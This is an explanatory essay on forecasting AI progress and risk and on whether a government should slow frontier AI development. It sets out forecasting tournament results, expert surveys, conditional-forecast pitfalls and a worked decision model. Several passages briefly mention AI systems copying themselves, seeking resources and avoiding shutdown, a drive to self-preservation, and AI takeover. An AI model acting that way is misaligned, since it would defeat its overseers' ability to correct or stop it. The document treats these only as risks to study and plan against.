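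Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also included questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. The largest surprises were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. MATH is a benchmark of competition math problems, MMLU of exam questions on many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

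| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But they are not independent, because anyone who expected slow progress in general would have missed all four. If their correlation is 0.5, they count as 1.6 independent results, and the ratio falls to about 5 to 1. That is still a good reason to trust the experts more on how fast AI improves.

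The superforecasters' caution about how fast the world changes hurt their forecasts on AI but served them better on green technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' had been $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

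Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both clearly beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average participant ahead of about five-sixths of the others. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

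In the tournament, the correlations between people's near-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. The organisers therefore couldn't use accuracy to tell whose long-term forecasts to trust, as they had hoped to do. This gives Ana some reason to doubt that test questions can identify the best judges of catastrophe. The evidence isn't strong, because 38 questions on mixed subjects measure skill only roughly, and a rough measure makes any correlation look smaller.

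Later scoring confirms that forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as the progress they expected in six months typically took between six and 18. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* also described faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

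Non-technical predictions have a poorer record. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo published in 2021. Most of its technical claims held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves before answering and then act as agents, but most of its claims about politics and culture did not. This matters for the question of whether to slow down because most of the arguments rest on the premises that people would use extra time well and that rivals would not slow, and both premises are mainly about politics.

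### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results thought its participants had not argued about AI for long enough, since they also had dozens of other questions to answer. The institute therefore ran a second project on AI alone in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. For eight weeks they read, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

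They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them.

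The participants also searched for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues measured each crux by how much closer the two sides expected to be once they knew the answer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A typical pair, with one person from each side, would expect the answer to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

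That number is small partly because possible increases and decreases cancel out on average. In one example from the study, a worried person starts with an estimate of 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, her estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. Her expected estimate is still 25%, since (0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%) = 25%. It has to be, because if she expected the answer to raise or lower her estimate on average, she should already have adjusted it.

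The two sides mostly found different questions most informative. The worried experts wanted to know about alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies would appear or AI systems would seek power in practice. Both sides also found it highly informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest that new evidence had appeared.

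The worried experts were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting. This difference is the subject of Sinick's essay. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried experts from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Each side already had an outside view, so telling both to compare AI with similar cases would not have settled the disagreement.

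The sceptics and the worried experts disagreed less about the distant future. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause a very bad outcome within a thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being, at 30%. The median worried expert put it at 40%. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but they differed about when it would displace humans as the main force in the world. The median date was 2045 among the worried experts and 2450 among the sceptics.

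The difference between a 20% risk of losing most of humanity and the sceptics' median of 0.12% matters for policy. To reduce the risk by even 0.1 percentage points, Carlsmith's lower threshold, a year's delay would have to remove one two-hundredth of a 20% risk but most of a 0.12% risk. One sceptic argued that the numbers shouldn't affect policy because a 1% chance and a 25% chance are both far too high, but the sceptics' median was well below 1%.

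The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the worried ones, so we can't infer from it how AI experts in general respond to argument. It suggests that two well-informed advisers who strongly disagree will probably still do so after two months of discussion, so Ana shouldn't wait for them to agree.

### Surveys of experts

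Larger surveys show that people who disagree about one question on AI often disagree about others too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work in or study AI, and their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, thinks others overstate the risks, believes we can switch off an AI that misbehaves, and wants very capable AI sooner. The other sees future AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and wants more caution. Someone who holds three beliefs from the same cluster may therefore hold them all for one reason, so Ana shouldn't count them as three separate reasons.

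The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Field suggests that explaining such concepts would improve the debate. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the link doesn't show that reading makes people worry. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the clusters disagree more about what to do than about whether to pay attention.

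Expert answers also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked instead about machines being able to do every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should not have been much later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

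Asking the same people repeatedly avoids some of these problems, because the wording stays constant. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2039.

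The panel also rated how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. There was no comparable narrowing during the eight weeks of argument, though that involved different people and a harder question. Perhaps sceptical forecasters change their minds more when they see AI improve than when they hear arguments that it might.

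Even this panel may underestimate the speed of AI progress. On 20 April 2026, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. The experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. A decision-maker who uses the 2050 date should therefore also ask what the policy would look like if the predicted event came much earlier.

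### Forecasts of what a policy would do

To decide about a slowdown, Ana needs a forecast of what happens if the government imposes it and another of what happens if it doesn't. Few people have published such forecasts, and no human panel seems to have published estimates of the risk of catastrophe both with and without a pause.

The closest attempt is a two-day workshop that the forecasting platform Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute in 2023. About 20 forecasters and specialists took part, and only five or six answered each question. Some programs let a language model act on its own by calling itself repeatedly, and participants put the chance that such programs would learn to improve themselves at 90%. Their estimate fell to 67% if the law stopped models from calling themselves this way, and to 60% if it also banned exporting or openly publishing powerful models. An enduring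 pause was one of the workshop's four scenarios for 2030, but the published forecasts didn't include the risk of catastrophe under such a pause.

We can check some of the workshop's simpler forecasts. Participants gave a 15% chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reports in October 2023, within months of the workshop, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Participants also gave a 45% chance that an open model would match GPT-4 by 2027, and several open models had done so by early 2025. These misses don't directly test the 67% estimate, but they are a reason not to treat it as precise.

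The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has compared worlds with different speeds of progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity.

| By | If AI progress is slow until 2030 | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

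The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts also expect benefits from the same rapid progress, including a ten-year jump in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases. The two surveys together don't show what the world would gain and lose from a deliberate slowdown, because progress in the slow scenario might be slow without any enforcement, simply because AI turned out to be hard to build. If governments held back AI that companies knew how to build, there would be a compute overhang and rivals, which the slow scenario may lack.

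A pilot study also found that assuming faster AI progress did not resolve forecasters' disagreement about harm. METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in pace before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI could match people on month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so that one fact would remove most of the disagreement about speed. For extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of Covid, the experts' medians were above 18% and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%, and assuming a tripled or even tenfold pace did not close that gap.

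AI forecasters may make policy forecasts more common. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard where four language models estimate catastrophic risks, along with preliminary forecasts for different policy scenarios. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier, the institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the researchers Alexander spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters on these.

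### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

A perfectly accurate conditional forecast can still point to the wrong policy. In Alexander's example, the economy may be worse in the years after the opposition wins an election, but that could be because a bad economy helped it win, not because of anything it did in office.

The same thing could happen with a pause, because governments are more likely to impose one after a frightening incident. The workshop participants agreed, giving limits on computing power a 30% chance by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first and 10% otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of an incident that reveals AI is more dangerous than people thought.

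| | Chance of a pause | Risk of catastrophe with a pause | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an incident | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| No incident | 5% | 1% | 2% |

A pause halves the risk of catastrophe in both cases. But because three-quarters of all pauses follow an incident, the overall risk is 7.8% with a pause and only 3.7% without one. A minister who saw only those two numbers, though both are accurate, would wrongly conclude that pausing doubles the risk.

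The remedy is to ask about each row separately. This is easy with one background fact, but ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could answer them all cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing how good such forecasts are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it as often as they like, so they can observe what the decision caused. A forecaster who does badly in the game is unlikely to do well in the real world, where politics is harder to predict, but doing well in the game would be weaker evidence of real-world skill.

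### The option nobody took

We can eventually check a forecast of an event against what happens, but a policy forecast compares outcomes with and without the policy, and we only observe one of them. If the government imposes a slowdown, nobody sees what would have happened without it. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the mathematical olympiad was plainly too low, but no similar result could refute a prediction that the slowdown will make no difference.

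We learn little even from the outcome we do see when the danger is rare. Suppose one adviser says a pause will cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 2.5%, and another says it will leave the risk at 5%. The government pauses and there is no catastrophe. The first adviser gave that result a 97.5% chance and the second gave it 95%, a ratio of 1.03. If Ana had thought them equally likely to be right, she should now give the first a 50.6% chance of being right.

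When their predictions failed, many of Tetlock's experts said that they had been almost right, that events would soon prove them right, or that something nobody could have foreseen had intervened. Tetlock could still score the original predictions. A pause in AI development would be harder to judge, because if nothing went wrong, the record would fit both supporters' claim that the pause had worked and opponents' claim that there had never been any danger.

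Ana can still ask for forecasts that can later be checked against events. She can ask how many serious flaws testers will find during a 60-day waiting period, whether companies will move research abroad, and how far behind Chinese models will be a year later, rather than whether the wait will prevent a catastrophe. Each of these three forecasts bears on somebody's argument about the waiting period. Several companies could also randomly assign their new models to wait either 14 or 60 days. Comparing the flaws found before use would show what the extra time achieves, although there would be few models to compare. A company should still hold back any model it already suspects is dangerous, regardless of its assignment.

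## A worked decision: how far to slow frontier AI development

Ana's forecasts will take months or years to check, but her minister has to decide now whether to back a proposal for the United States to make its AI companies slow their capability gains for two years from January 2027. The alternative is to leave the pace to the companies, one of which, Anthropic, has promised a 14-day waiting period. Ana has to judge whether slowing would lead to a better outcome, counting the downsides of delay as well as the risk it removes. She starts with a 50% probability that it would. All her inputs are illustrative.

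### From 74% to 46%

Ana has six weak arguments for slowing, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Three depend on someone using the extra time well: safety work takes time, AI agents have already caused incidents, and the public should have a say. The other three depend on AI soon becoming dangerous at the current pace: AI is speeding up AI research, competition rewards haste, and nobody knows where the danger begins. She guesses that the correlation is 0.5 within each group and zero between them.

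Her one argument against slowing, that rivals could take the lead, has a ratio of 4. She will later count the deaths caused by delay as part of the harm from a mistaken slowdown. She gives the remaining objections ratios close to 1 because they mostly concern long or permanent halts.

By the correction formula, each group of three counts as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5 independent arguments.

| Step | If all six are independent | Corrected for dependence |
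|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 | 1 |
| First group | × 1.5³ = 3.38 | × 1.5^1.5 = 1.84 |
| Second group | × 1.5³ = 3.38 | × 1.5^1.5 = 1.84 |
| Odds after both groups | 11.4 | 3.38 |
| Argument about rivals | ÷ 4 | ÷ 4 |
| Final odds | 2.85 | 0.84 |
| Probability that slowing is better | 74% | 46% |

### The break-even probability

Ana might still advise slowing at 46%, if a mistaken slowdown would cost less than a justified one would gain. Call the gain *G* if slowing is right and the loss *L* if it is wrong. With a probability *p* that slowing is right, it has a positive expected value when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

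*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

Doctors use the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* explains that Pauker and Kassirer, who devised the threshold model, asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold in an equivalent form, 1 ÷ (1 + benefit ÷ harm). If a drug helps a sick patient twice as much as it harms a healthy one, the doctor should prescribe it when the chance of disease is above 33%.

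If *L* is half of *G*, Ana's threshold is also 33%, so she should advise slowing. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 50, slowing has an expected value of (0.46 × 100) − (0.54 × 50), or about +19. If the loss is also 100, the threshold rises to 50%, the expected value falls to about −8, and she should advise against slowing.

The rule is equivalent to odds × (*G* ÷ *L*) > 1, so doubling the gain relative to the loss strengthens the case for slowing as much as a new independent argument with a ratio of 2 would.

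Ana has to count the chance that rivals take the lead only in the likelihood ratio, and how bad that would be only in *L*. Someone who dreads a Chinese lead may raise both numbers out of the same fear, and so count it twice.

### Which input matters most

Ana now varies one input at a time, starting from the case where *L* is half of *G*.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Probability that slowing is better | Threshold | Decision changes at |
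|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation within each group | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 74% to 36% | 33% | No value |
| Ratio of each weak argument | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 30% to 59% | 33% | 1.26 |
| Ratio of the argument about rivals | 4 | 2 to 8 | 63% to 30% | 33% | 6.75 |
| Loss divided by gain | 0.5 | 0.1 to 2 | 46% | 9% to 67% | 0.84 |

The correlation between the arguments affects the probability most, but with these stakes no value of it changes the decision. If the loss equalled the gain, the threshold would be 50% and the correlation would matter, because the probability is 74% when the arguments are treated as independent and 46% after correcting for correlation.

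The stakes matter most overall because people disagree about them most. The highest value of *L* ÷ *G* in the table is 20 times the lowest, while the full range of correlations changes the odds by a factor of about 5, and the range for the argument about rivals changes them by a factor of 4. The disagreement about stakes may be even larger than the table shows, since Grace considers the stakes of over-regulation minuscule and some of her opponents consider a long halt nearly as bad as extinction.

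However, an error of a given size matters most when it affects all the weak arguments. If all six ratios should be 10% lower, the odds fall by 27%, because the six count as three independent arguments and the reduction applies three times. Lowering *G* by 10% weakens the case by only 10%. Ana should therefore spend less time refining the correlation than asking how much harm a mistaken slowdown would do and whether she has overrated all six arguments.

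### How much time the options buy

The benefit of slowing AI development depends partly on how long a policy delays it, which can be much less time than the policy's name suggests. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates for three smaller options. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Option | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
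|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The third option, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, would delay dangerous capabilities by an estimated two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The figures for the longer waiting period are based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and those for the shorter one on the assumption that companies maintain it throughout the period of rapid progress. All of these medians come from wide ranges.

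*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström made a simpler calculation for the 14-day wait, assuming six more generations of models before humans lose control and no progress during any wait. He got a delay of 84 days (6 × 14), and considered even that optimistic.

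Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's present proposals would not buy the extra year or two he had hoped to gain from pacing, but a larger option might. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a compute cap, which works immediately, with a rule that only older models may assist research, which has more effect later.

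Apart from Häggström's sum, all these estimates come from the same small group or its model, so their agreement is weak evidence. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the model and got February 2029 for the automation of nearly all white-collar work, whereas the AI Futures Project's median is July 2027. Most of the gap comes from one assumption about how quickly AI improves at choosing research that proves valuable outside the laboratory. If that skill improves as fast as the project assumes, the adapted model gives June 2027. This one uncertain input shifts the date by 20 months, several times the delay from a 60-day wait.

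Buying time is also only part of what a policy achieves. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has already delayed some of its training. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's main reasons, which were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's two to three days, since a company can lose weeks of its lead while its research continues and dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. If the six weeks make the weights much harder to steal, the delay may be worthwhile even though it buys little time.

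Safety work can also increase without any delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that gives safety research some of the compute it would otherwise use to serve customers. Doing this early lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. The starting risks and the rate at which safety research reduces danger are assumptions, but Ana should still compare the slowdown with this option as well as with business as usual. If a company can get most of the gain by diverting compute from customers, *G* for slowing is smaller.

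### Starting with a step that can be undone

A 60-day waiting period gains less than a two-year slowdown if slowing is right, because it provides months rather than years. It also loses less if slowing is wrong, because it does customers little harm and the government can drop the rule. Suppose the two-year slowdown has a gain and a loss of 100 each, while the waiting period has a gain of 10 and a loss of 2. The waiting period's threshold is then 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%, so Ana should support it at 46% even though she should reject the longer slowdown.

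A low threshold shows only that a step is better than doing nothing. The waiting period has an expected value of about +3.5, compared with −8 for the slowdown. But if the slowdown's loss were 50, its expected value would be +19, and choosing the waiting period instead would give up most of that benefit.

A small step can also provide information. Suppose the minister tries the waiting period first, and testers have a 60% chance of finding serious flaws during it if slowing is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Finding flaws has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises Ana's estimate from 46% to 72%. Finding none lowers it to 30%. If slowing gains 100 when it is right and loses 100 when it is wrong, she would then recommend the two-year slowdown only if testers found flaws. That plan has an expected value of about +17, before subtracting any loss from starting later, compared with −8 for slowing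 at once and zero for never slowing.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a wait that lawmakers could adjust in this way. A company would file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, and for a fixed period could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90 as flaws became harder to find. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to counter a harmful model already at large. The company could go on training during the wait, since stopping would let unused progress build up.

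Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause for a similar reason. He thinks halting and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, whereas a government that paces development can speed it up or slow it down as conditions change. But he complains that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, and a rule can be adjusted only if it states who adjusts it and on what grounds.

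The case for starting small assumes there is time to learn. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a year-long trial might end too late to be useful. Continuing at full speed is also a choice, and no government can reverse it if it leads to an AI that nobody can control.

### How an opponent and an advocate would change the inputs

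An opponent of slowing would start with the argument about rivals. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* describes President Trump's warning that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. An advocate of a full pause would give that argument less weight and consider the harm from delay small compared with catastrophe. In this table, both accept Ana's starting probability and her correlation of 0.5.

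| Input or result | Ana | Opponent | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of each weak argument | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Ratio of the argument about rivals | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Loss divided by gain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Probability that slowing is better | 46% | 22% | 80% |
| Threshold | 33% | 50% | 9% |
| Decision | Slow | Don't slow | Slow |

With these numbers, the opponent would change sides if they accepted the advocate's view of the stakes, because 22% is well above 9%. The advocate would still favour slowing with the opponent's stakes, because 80% is above 50%. The two should therefore probably focus their discussion on how much harm a mistaken slowdown would do.

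*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the American advantage over China is mainly in computing power, where the United States leads by about nine to one, rather than in a few months of research. As AI does more of the work, more computing power increasingly means faster research and more AI workers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the American models they could steal or distil would be less capable. Distilling means training a model on another model's outputs.

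Both arguments give the opponent reason to lower the ratio of 8, but both would be weaker if American controls on chip exports failed. Parrack lists such a failure among the possible objections, and if China had plenty of chips, it would also depend less on copying. With the opponent's other inputs unchanged, the ratio would have to fall below about 2.2 to change the decision.

The advocate may agree with Ana's verdict on the two-year slowdown and still consider it a poor choice. If alignment takes many years, as Lifland expects, an extra four months may achieve almost nothing, so the gain becomes large only for long delays. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, with no set date. Häggström also objects to using full speed as the comparison, because a company can abandon the project. To satisfy these critics, Ana would have to estimate a separate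 probability, gain and loss for a full pause, and include the risks of a permanent ban, which she could leave out here.

### Deciding without agreed probabilities

If the minister's advisers can't agree on any of these numbers, they can use robust decision making, a method developed at the research organisation RAND. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the method as running the analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast, use a computer to test it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then ask what people would have to believe to prefer a different plan.

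One early user was a water agency in Southern California, whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures and found that it cost at least 20% more than expected in nearly 120 of them. The high costs came from a combination of at least 10% less rain and snow, less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. The agency then considered starting with the same steps but reviewing the plan every five years and correcting it if supply fell too far behind demand. This version was too expensive in only about 30 futures. Adding more water recycling and storage reduced that number to 25.

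RAND also used the method when Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack, and concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain inputs and found that the result depended mostly on two of them, the chance of a very large attack and how much Congress would pay. Under almost any other assumption about payments, the guarantee saved money. Congress renewed it. These are RAND's accounts of its own work, so they are better evidence of how the method works than of how often it succeeds.

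Ana can do a small version by hand. She takes three correlations (0, 0.5 and 1), three ratios for the weak arguments (1.2, 1.5 and 1.8) and three for the argument about rivals (2, 4 and 8). That makes 27 combinations, which she tests with four levels of stakes.

| Loss divided by gain | Combinations in which slowing is better, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 19 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 |

Advisers who agree that the loss from a mistaken slowdown would be at most a tenth of the gain from a justified one can stop arguing about China, because slowing is the better choice in every combination. If they think the loss would be twice the gain, slowing is better in only six combinations, and in five of those the arguments within each group are completely independent. These counts aren't probabilities, and Ana could raise them just by testing more values that favour slowing. She should show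 the minister the values at which the decision changes rather than the share of cases on each side.

RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI. It recommends measures that would help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep its long-term options open. The strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to restrict its pace. A government could follow it while its advisers still disagreed about slowing, but it wouldn't answer the minister's question.

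A plan like the water agency's would come closer. The government could start with a 60-day waiting period and review it every six months. It would lengthen the period if testers kept finding serious flaws in the last two weeks, and shorten it if the American lead over China fell below a set number of months. Supporters and opponents would have to agree on these conditions in advance, but not on the chance of catastrophe. If both conditions were met at once, the minister would again have to weigh the extra safety against the lead.
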